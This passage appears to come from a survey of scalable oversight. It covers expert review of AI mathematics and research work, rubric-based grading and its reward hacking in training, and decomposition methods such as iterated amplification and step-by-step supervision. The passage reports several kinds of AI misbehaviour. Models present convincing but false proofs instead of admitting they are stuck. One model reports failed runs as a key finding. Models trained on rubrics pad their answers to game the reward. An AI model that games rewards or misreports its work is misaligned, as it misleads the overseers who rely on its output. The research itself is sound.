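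Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. A novice can check whether an astronomer's past predictions came true without learning any astronomy. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner can see that the engine runs again after a mechanic's repair.

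A track record also works best as evidence for models, which can answer thousands of test questions in a day. But each record covers only one version of a model on one kind of question. In First Proof, the referees' reports led the editors to rate two of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions essentially flawless and reject four. All ten were attempts at research mathematics, so even with a record in the right subject, a novice could not have known which of the model's next ten proofs to believe.

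People with good track records can vouch for others whose work a novice can't assess. Expert review of AI answers relies on such vouching, and it works better when the experts agree.

### How far mathematicians agree about a proof

Experts should agree more in mathematics than in other fields. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 research-level problems and asked each problem's author to grade the models' proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution). The author learned which model wrote a proof only after grading it. For a small subset, several mathematicians graded the same answers. They gave the same grade in 56.2% of cases and came within one point of each other in 89.6%.

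The higher figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because two people who picked grades at random would come within one point of each other 62.5% of the time and match exactly 25% of the time. The meaning of a one-point difference also depends on where it falls on the scale. Graders who choose between 2 and 3 disagree about whether a proof is complete, while those who choose between 0 and 1 disagree about how much credit a failed attempt deserves. Graders also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model had found a key insight. Excluding cases where somebody was unsure, agreement on these ranged from 66.7% to 93.7%. Schmitt and colleagues attribute the variation to how subjective the categories are, because mathematicians differ in what they find useful.

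Expert grading still revealed things that an automatic check would have missed. Graders judged that 10% of the solutions showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a concept. The models almost never reported being stuck and instead presented convincing but incorrect proofs. Many problems come with follow-up questions that have a single final answer, which a program can mark. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on those but completely solved only an estimated 49% of the main problems, partly because a follow-up question requires less than a full proof.

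First Proof tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from academic teams, which call publicly available models many times for each problem. The problems came from mathematicians' unpublished work, and each had a known proof of at most eight pages. The systems produced 39 solutions, with one missing because of a technical fault. Two or three specialists refereed each solution, and the editors combined the reports on each solution into a single verdict.

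| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Momus's makers report that software faults corrupted parts of its run, so it can probably do better than its row shows. Across all four systems, 17 solutions received one of the two passing verdicts, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

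The editors report that the referees made the same recommendation for most solutions. This agreement looks better than the IMProofBench figure, and a clear rule may have helped. Referees chose between minor and major revisions by asking themselves whether they would trust a specialist's correction without checking it. But they worked in the same building for two days and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

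The clearest dispute concerned a solution in algebraic geometry and combinatorics. It relied on a fact presented as known, with two citations, but one source proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. After spending a long time on the missing step, the referees concluded that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether this called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors chose rejection. The referees agreed about the mathematics, so they needed more precise definitions of these two categories rather than more expertise.

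The grading standard also affected the verdicts on a geometry problem about a mathematical version of paper Möbius bands. Three solutions followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of them never cited it. One of these two adapted parts of his paper line by line and kept his labels. The editors noted that a journal would probably have rejected such a submission from a person at once. It received "minor revisions" because they had told referees to give any comprehensible, correct solution at least that rating, however bad its citations. Under a journal's usual standards, the same reports would have produced a different score for AI mathematics.

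### Agreement about research proposals

Nobody can check a research proposal line by line, so agreement is harder to get. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge AI safety research proposals. They first had to find cases on which human researchers agreed. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write several proposals for each of a set of research questions. Experienced safety researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were.

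Four researchers assessed each set of proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the preferences of researchers in different pairs, so a researcher could not raise measured agreement just by persuading their partner.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only preferences researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 comparisons, with estimated agreement of 77%. For that estimate, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other pair, so different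 people may have scored the two proposals. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both proposals, which was the case for only 50 of the 92 comparisons.

Some of the rise in agreement reflects better judgement. Transcripts showed that people sometimes disagreed because one of them had misread a proposal, which a short conversation can fix. Filtering out close cases also raises agreement, but without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose experts agree on 90% of clear cases and 50% of close ones, and a quarter of all cases are clear. Their overall agreement is 60%, and it rises to 90% if researchers discard the close cases.

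TASTE discards comparisons on which researchers were unsure or saw little difference. A funder who has rejected the obviously weak proposals faces mostly that kind of choice, so a high score on TASTE would not show that a model could help. The filter also relies on people's own confidence, which in Bowman's experiment grew faster than their accuracy. If most of a field is wrong about which methods work, its members may well be confident and agree with one another, and their mistaken judgments would then pass every stage of the filter.

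The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% on 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different research questions. If those were among the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

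The models had no discussion stage, so TASTE compares them with researchers who had discussed the proposals. Strong performance on other tasks did not reliably carry over. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

### Grading a model as an employee

Epoch AI had people grade how well models did its own work, by the standards it applies to its staff. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

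One error shows why the grader needs to know the kind of work being graded. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader unfamiliar with such experiments might well have accepted this finding, because the experiment had run and produced a striking result. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts but still produced one too cluttered to communicate its point.

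None of the six recent models in Hong's November report met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which weakens the case for saving expert time by letting models grade themselves.

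These grades reflect one organisation's needs and tastes. A different employer might have liked the crowded chart, but would be unlikely to accept the misread experiment. Epoch can also observe whether it ends up using the work, which TASTE can't measure. It removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

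### The supply of expert attention

First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem. Its 30 referees met at Harvard for two days. If all 30 worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of a specialist's time to review. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its solutions for about $12 each. The more elaborate systems cost far more, up to $951 for a single problem, and the referees rejected that solution.

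Expert review is limited by the supply of specialists as well as by money. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took 5.8 hours to write nine of its solutions one after another. At that rate, one copy running continuously would write about 37 a day, while the 30 referees reviewed about 20 a day. The queue would grow by about 17 solutions a day, or by more than 50 with a second copy. Paying referees more would attract some people who had declined, but it would not quickly create new specialists.

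Some fields have very few experts to recruit as reviewers. One First Proof solution concerned von Neumann algebras, a branch of analysis. A referee thought its approach was correct, but that only a limited number of experts could understand the solution as written and that one of them would need two days to a week to repair it. Reviewers in such a small field are also likely to have trained together or to have a stake in one another's work, which weakens two of Goldman's sources of evidence, agreement and freedom from bias.

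Repeated testing also makes experts less willing to help. Contributors to IMProofBench told its organisers that they joined for access to leading models, curiosity about the answers, and a chance of co-authorship. These are stronger reasons to write a problem and grade the first few attempts than to grade the twentieth model's attempt two years later. Schmitt and colleagues expect gaps in the scores because question authors may no longer have time for older questions. First Proof gave each referee modest research funding.

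Developers can save expert time by auditing a random sample of approved answers. If experts examine 100 and find 20 wrong, the error rate among all approved answers is probably between 12% and 28%. But the audit doesn't identify the wrong answers outside the sample. Experts also have to repeat the audit, because further training changes which mistakes the model makes and how hard they are to detect.

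### When no expert is good enough

Expert review works as long as specialists can assess the answer, even if the model has outdone them. For the problem about the random process, ProofCouncil found an argument that the problem's authors had not used, and proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees could follow the proof and rated it essentially flawless.

First Proof's first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. The organisers found some of the AI solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, even though mathematicians had already solved every problem, as they had in the second round. People who ask a model about an open question have no human solution to compare with the model's. IMProofBench describes 23 of its 77 problems as open research questions. On these, a grader can look for errors in a proof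 but can't compare its conclusion with a known result.

A model that judged research proposals better than the experts would be hard to recognise. TASTE would mark it wrong whenever it disagreed with the researchers, even when it had correctly predicted which projects would succeed. A low score could come from poor judgement, chance in a sample of 92, or, in principle, superior judgement. Poor judgement or chance is much more likely for today's models, but the score alone can't rule out superior judgement.

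To find out, somebody would have to carry out both projects in many of the pairs and see which did better. That would give the model the kind of track record Goldman recommends. But anyone can see whether an eclipse happens, while judging whether a research project succeeded usually takes an expert, and experts may still disagree after reading the results.

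## Written grading criteria

In First Proof, a specialist spent about a day and a half reviewing each solution. With a rubric, the specialist does most of that work before the model answers, by listing what a good answer to a particular question should include or avoid and giving each item a weight. A different grader, usually another AI model, then checks every answer against the list. Instead of deciding whether an answer is good overall, the grader answers a dozen or more smaller questions, such as "Does it mention muscle pain as a side effect?" The rubric splits up only the judging, and the model still does the whole task in one piece.

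### From criteria to a reward

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) print a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of its 16 criteria requires the answer to say that cases peak between ages 2 and 3. Another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", so a correct explanation in other words would lose points. The rubric comes from RubricHub, a collection of criteria generated automatically from reference answers.

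The grader is the model that applies a rubric. It receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) told their graders to mark a criterion with several parts as true only if the answer satisfied every part. They made an exception for lists that follow words like "such as", where one example is enough.

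A simple weighted average turns these verdicts into a reward. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a rubric for the statin question gives weight 5 to explaining how the patient's risk of a heart attack affects the decision, 3 to mentioning muscle pain, and 2 to suggesting a talk with a doctor. An answer that meets every criterion except the one on muscle pain earns $(5+2)/10 = 0.7$. It would still earn 0.7 if it also included the claim that people on statins no longer need to exercise, because no criterion covers exercise.

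An author who foresees that mistake can add a criterion for it with a negative weight, say −4. Mahmoud and colleagues give credit for avoiding such faults:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k s_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-s_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The answer would then earn $11/14$ (about 0.79) without the false claim and $7/14$ (0.5) with it. The penalty works only for mistakes that the author thought of.

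Training then proceeds as with a verifiable reward. In both of these studies, the model made 16 attempts at each question.

### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Software generated some of the conversations, and people trying to expose models' weaknesses produced others. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grades answers against these criteria.

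To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians apply 34 criteria that many conversations share. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two physicians, and 77% of all verdicts were "met". Two people who said "met" at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but they often disagreed even about a single written criterion.

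HealthBench's own analysis calculated agreement differently and found 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the grader. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. A grader that marked every criterion as met would match 77% of the verdicts but score only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-generated search summaries, repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. GPT-4.1 can therefore substitute for a physician fairly well when applying these criteria, though this doesn't establish that either is right.

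Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Most of the variation depended on the particular case, and the researchers could explain little of it. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Physicians may fill in missing details differently, so more complete questions might improve agreement more than a better panel would.

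HealthBench is still in use. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers and that the company turns their feedback into rubrics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra a HealthBench score of 58.3, against 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models, beyond which higher scores would mean little. It recommends a newer set of clinicians' questions, HealthBench Professional, on which Astra scores 64.7 and Sol 60.5.

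OpenAI corrects HealthBench scores for length, subtracting about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. A model trained on rubrics without such a correction can raise its score by writing longer answers.

### Graders that credit unmet criteria

Rubric training can go wrong because the grader credits an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their May 2026 study to separate these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and scientific questions with RubricHub rubrics. In each subject they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

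A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
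|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65% is a share of newly credited criteria, not of the medical model's total reward. It could rise simply because the model ran out of real improvements to make, but the answers also got worse. Under the weak medical grader, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts peaked at 0.379 after 250 steps and fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in rejected credits.

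In about a third of the errors, the largest group, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. Graders also gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or for passages on the right topic that never made the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A better grader of this kind therefore seems to make the same types of errors less often.

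The two graders differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate any single fault. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults instead. They trained a small model on HealthBench and, in one run, added a bonus whenever an answer praised itself. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. A bonus for a particular layout did no visible harm on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced that layout and so had little chance to discover the bonus.

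### Rubrics that leave something out

The strong medical grader agreed closely with the panel, but this didn't make the trained model's answers better overall. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred answers from the original model, from before rubric training, on 78%. Without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

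| Average rating without the rubric | Before rubric training | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that completeness rose and correctness fell because of what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to avoiding faults, and only 3.6% to criteria that required the grader to check whether the answer was true. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the main facts an answer needs but not every false claim a model might make.

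Training on such a rubric rewards guessing. If an extra sentence has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion that carries a fifth of the total weight, adding it raises the expected reward by 0.06. A false sentence usually doesn't lower the reward. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers can contain more errors even if the model's error rate per claim stays the same. If one claim in 20 is false, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with thirty has a 79% chance. The study's data roughly fit this explanation. Answers that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many of these criteria they met. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They didn't retrain the model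 on rubrics with a different balance, which would have been a more direct test.

The preference for the original model also depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. The judges without a rubric still had written instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This probably increased their preference for the original model's answers. The judges were also all AI models, so they could share blind spots with the graders.

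On HealthBench's questions, the overall rating fell much less, by 0.24 points, and the safety rating didn't fall. A likely reason is that the answers grew less on these questions, to 3,444 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But the rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in these ratings, because the model hadn't trained on them and the judges didn't see them.

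### Better graders, changing rubrics and hidden criteria

A better grader wrongly credits fewer criteria. The medical model trained with the strong grader improved from 21.4% to 31.6% on HealthBench, while the one trained with the weak grader peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong grader, the overall rating from judges without a rubric fell less than half as far as with the weak grader in medicine, and about a fifth as far in science. It still fell because even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly ignores whatever the rubric omits. Better graders also cost more. Yang and colleagues paid 20 times as much per word of input for their stronger model as for GPT-4o-mini, and training requires a verdict on every attempt.

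Developers could instead **stop training earlier**. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model the rubric while it wrote answers, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the point where the panel's score peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop without needing a panel. It wouldn't have revealed the omissions. With the strong grader, the likelihood kept rising to the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

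**Revising the rubric during training** addresses omissions more directly. If the model starts to claim that statins make exercise unnecessary, somebody can add a criterion against it. Mahmoud and colleagues list this as a next step but did not test it. But somebody has to notice the new mistake, which takes the same knowledge as writing the original rubric.

Yang and colleagues tested a more limited revision that changed only the weights of the criteria. At each step, this method gave more weight to criteria that some attempts met and others didn't, since those best separate the attempts. It did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because it gave more weight to the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

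Their own proposal, published in August 2026, is to **hide some criteria at random**. Before each training step, the algorithm removes perhaps half of a rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 attempts at a question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. Suppose a model has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary because one criterion requires good organisation. The summary now earns reward only on steps that include that criterion, while an answer that is good in many ways scores well on most selections of criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

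Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, then graded Qwen3-8B's answers to different questions with different rubrics. The late averages in the table cover training steps 400 to 600.

| Training rubric | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
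| About 30% of criteria hidden | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| Reweighted | 31.0% | 27.0% | not tested | not tested |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden and 21.5 points with none hidden. In medicine, the best scores barely differed, so a developer who could tell when to stop would gain little from hiding criteria. Hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the question.

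Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so hiding one version leaves the other in force. If the algorithm independently hides each of two duplicates on half the steps, it hides both on only a quarter of them. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's late average by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Nearly all of these results come from a single training run per condition, and the smaller gains could be due to chance.

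The stronger model in this experiment also graded with a rubric, so the results show that hiding criteria made the trained model's skills carry over better to new questions and a stricter grader, but not that it reduced false claims on matters that no criterion covers. In the statin example, the advice about exercise would lose no points whichever criteria the algorithm hid.

### What an evaluator without the knowledge can use

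A good rubric lets evaluators check for facts they couldn't have supplied themselves. An evaluator who has never heard of nursemaid's elbow can check whether an answer says it is most common between ages 2 and 3. In Mahmoud's medical rubrics, about half the weight went to specific statements like this. An expert writes each rubric once, and a grader can apply it to thousands of answers.

Such a criterion is easy to check because it contains the answer. Before any rubric training, Mahmoud's medical model earned about 25% of the available reward, but it earned 75% when the researchers put the criteria into its instructions. The model may have gained partly by learning what the author wanted and partly by copying facts from the criteria. The author had to know those facts to write the criteria.

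Other criteria don't make judging easier for a non-expert. Checking a reasonable criterion such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements" takes as much medical knowledge as judging the answer without a rubric. A non-expert also can't tell whether the rubric is right. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical research, bases its criteria on published reviews of the evidence rather than on one physician's opinion. Its author drafted the criteria, and physicians haven't finished checking them. Until they do, a model could lose points for a correct answer because a criterion is wrong, as with the incorrect answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam.

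Even experts may soon struggle to write rubrics for the best answers. OpenAI asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated these answers lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. A physician may recognise a good point in an answer that they would not have thought of, but a rubric written beforehand gives credit for that point only if its author anticipated it. A grader using a rubric based on the known proof of a theorem could mark down a valid proof that takes another route, such as ProofCouncil's. No expert can list beforehand what will make the idea in a research proposal succeed.

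## Splitting a question into parts people can check

Decomposition splits the work behind an answer, or the argument for it, into parts that people answer or check separately and then combine. A rubric lists qualities the finished answer should have, so that people can judge it on each one. For the statin question, a rubric might ask whether the answer mentions muscle pain. Decomposing the question means asking how likely this patient is to have a heart attack in the next ten years, how far a statin would lower that chance, how often statins cause muscle pain, and how much the patient would mind taking a tablet every day. The hope is that someone who can't judge the whole answer can still judge every part of it.

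### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues suggested decomposition for tasks that no single person can understand well enough to judge. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats a short cycle:

1. A person receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the smaller question.
3. After a fixed number of smaller questions, the person answers the original one.
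4. The model trains to give the person's final answer directly, without the smaller questions.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only the questions they could answer alone. The model learns to copy those simple answers. The person can then use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of that person, each handling a small piece. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training examples.

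For example, a person choosing between two designs for a city's transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to questions about construction and maintenance, and eventually to something a person can look up, such as what a similar line cost to build. Combining the answers also involves value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. The model has to learn these from how the person combines the answers, because nobody writes the goal down separately.

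The experiments used five computing puzzles, and a program did the splitting instead of a person. In one puzzle, a fixed rule $\sigma$ rearranges 64 items, and the model has to say where item $x$ will be after, say, 40 rearrangements. The program splits the question in half:

$$\sigma^{40}(x) = \sigma^{20}\big(\sigma^{20}(x)\big).$$

The splitting program divides the question of where an item will be after 40 rearrangements into two parts. The first is where the item will be after 20 rearrangements, and the second is where an item starting from that place will be after 20 more. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But Christiano and colleagues already knew an exact way to split each puzzle,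 and they acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split realistic tasks.

### Recursive reward modelling

Decomposition can also apply to the judging alone. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people first train a model on tasks they can judge without help. That model then helps them judge the next model's work on a harder task, and each new model helps them judge the one after it.

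Suppose a model has to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every verdict would take evaluators far too long, so a helper summarises the plot, describes how the characters develop and checks the grammar. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helper on each one separately. For a research paper, the helper would check whether the experiments were done properly and whether the result is new. The model that writes the novel or the paper can work in any way, since only the judging is split up. Leike and colleagues describe this method as a form of iterated amplification that trains the model on a learned reward instead of on answers to copy.

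The novel example comes close to a rubric, because some of the helpers' jobs correspond to qualities of the book. It also shares a rubric's main weakness, which is that it can leave something out. Leike and colleagues warn that the split must cover everything that matters, since training may make any unchecked aspect worse. If no helper looks for plagiarism, for example, the model may learn to copy. They suggest having one model propose how to split the judging and another look for what the split omits. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next model.

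### Summarising books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran the main early test with human evaluators in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. They estimated that collecting feedback from people who had read the whole book would cost over 50 times as much per example as their method.

A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of about 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level it also saw earlier summaries from the same level for context. Evaluators wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, either a passage or a group of summaries from the level below. The researchers used these comparisons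 to train the model with RLHF.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other person's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but averaged much higher.

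Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to mistakes carried up from lower levels. Splitting the book also caused mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for "her hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The summary of a passage in a mystery novel may leave out a clue that looks unimportant until the last chapter. A slow build-up of resentment between two characters can also disappear from the summary if each sign of it is too small to mention.

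The experiment showed that people can train a model on a task without reading everything they would need to judge the final result. Wu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on whole-book feedback, so nobody knows how much splitting the task reduced the quality of the summaries. Any of the evaluators could have judged a summary given enough time to read the book, but a person with no medical training may be unable to judge even a small part of a medical argument.

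### Grading each step of a solution

A written solution to a mathematics problem is already split into steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models built from GPT-4 to compare outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. Evaluators marked each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mainly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because each one exposed a mistake in the reward model. The final training set contained about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

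The reward model learned to estimate the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is right. The score for a whole solution is the estimated probability that every step is right:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

A solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 scores only 0.27, so a single doubtful step is enough to sink it.

To test the reward model, the researchers had it choose the best of many solutions to each problem. On 500 problems from a difficult mathematics benchmark, 78.2% of its choices had the right final answer. On more than 200 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, 72.9% did, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for picking the most common answer. The comparison between the two reward models is not entirely fair, because they were trained on different sets of solutions. Step-by-step grading still did better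 in a smaller experiment with identical solutions, though the grades there came from the large reward model instead of people.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about answers that evaluators can't check. The evaluators could see the correct final answer, so they usually knew that a solution contained a mistake before they started looking for it. The researchers also used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on the scores, so it could not learn which bad steps the reward model fails to catch. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic faults in the reward model.

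Models may not need a verdict on every step to learn. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from one score for a whole attempt is statistically no harder than learning from a score for every step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The proof requires training data that adequately cover the situations the trained model will face. It also assumes that the score for the whole attempt is the sum of the true scores for its steps. Scores from an answer key don't meet this condition if good reasoning is part of the target, because a right answer reached by bad reasoning gets full marks. Nor do scores from an evaluator who approves whatever reads well. The theorem therefore weakens the case for grading steps merely to make learning more efficient. It doesn't help when nobody can score the whole attempt correctly, which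 is the main reason for splitting it up.

Somebody still has to judge the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that the model's reasoning is fully readable, but that judging whether each step is valid may require human experts or formal verification. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on step grading still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. If a model searches for documents as it works, a judge must also check that the documents support each step. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step grading to biology lab protocols. Its checking model also judges the whole protocol separately, which seems sensible because two steps can each be reasonable and still not work together.

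### When a question splits well

The argument for decomposition depends on three assumptions:

1. The question splits into parts that together settle it.
2. Each part is easier to judge than the whole.
3. The verdicts on the parts combine reliably into a verdict on the whole.

Proofs come closest to satisfying these conditions, because if every step follows from the earlier ones, the conclusion does too. But some steps are much harder to check than others. The single line "It follows easily" may hide most of the difficulty, and a line citing a known theorem may need a specialist who has read the source. A step can also look right by itself but fail to supply what a later step needs. In Fukui's argument about magic squares, a judge who saw only the statement about polynomials would have accepted it, because it was true. People can also sometimes tell that an argument is wrong without being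 able to locate the flaw, which matters especially for debate.

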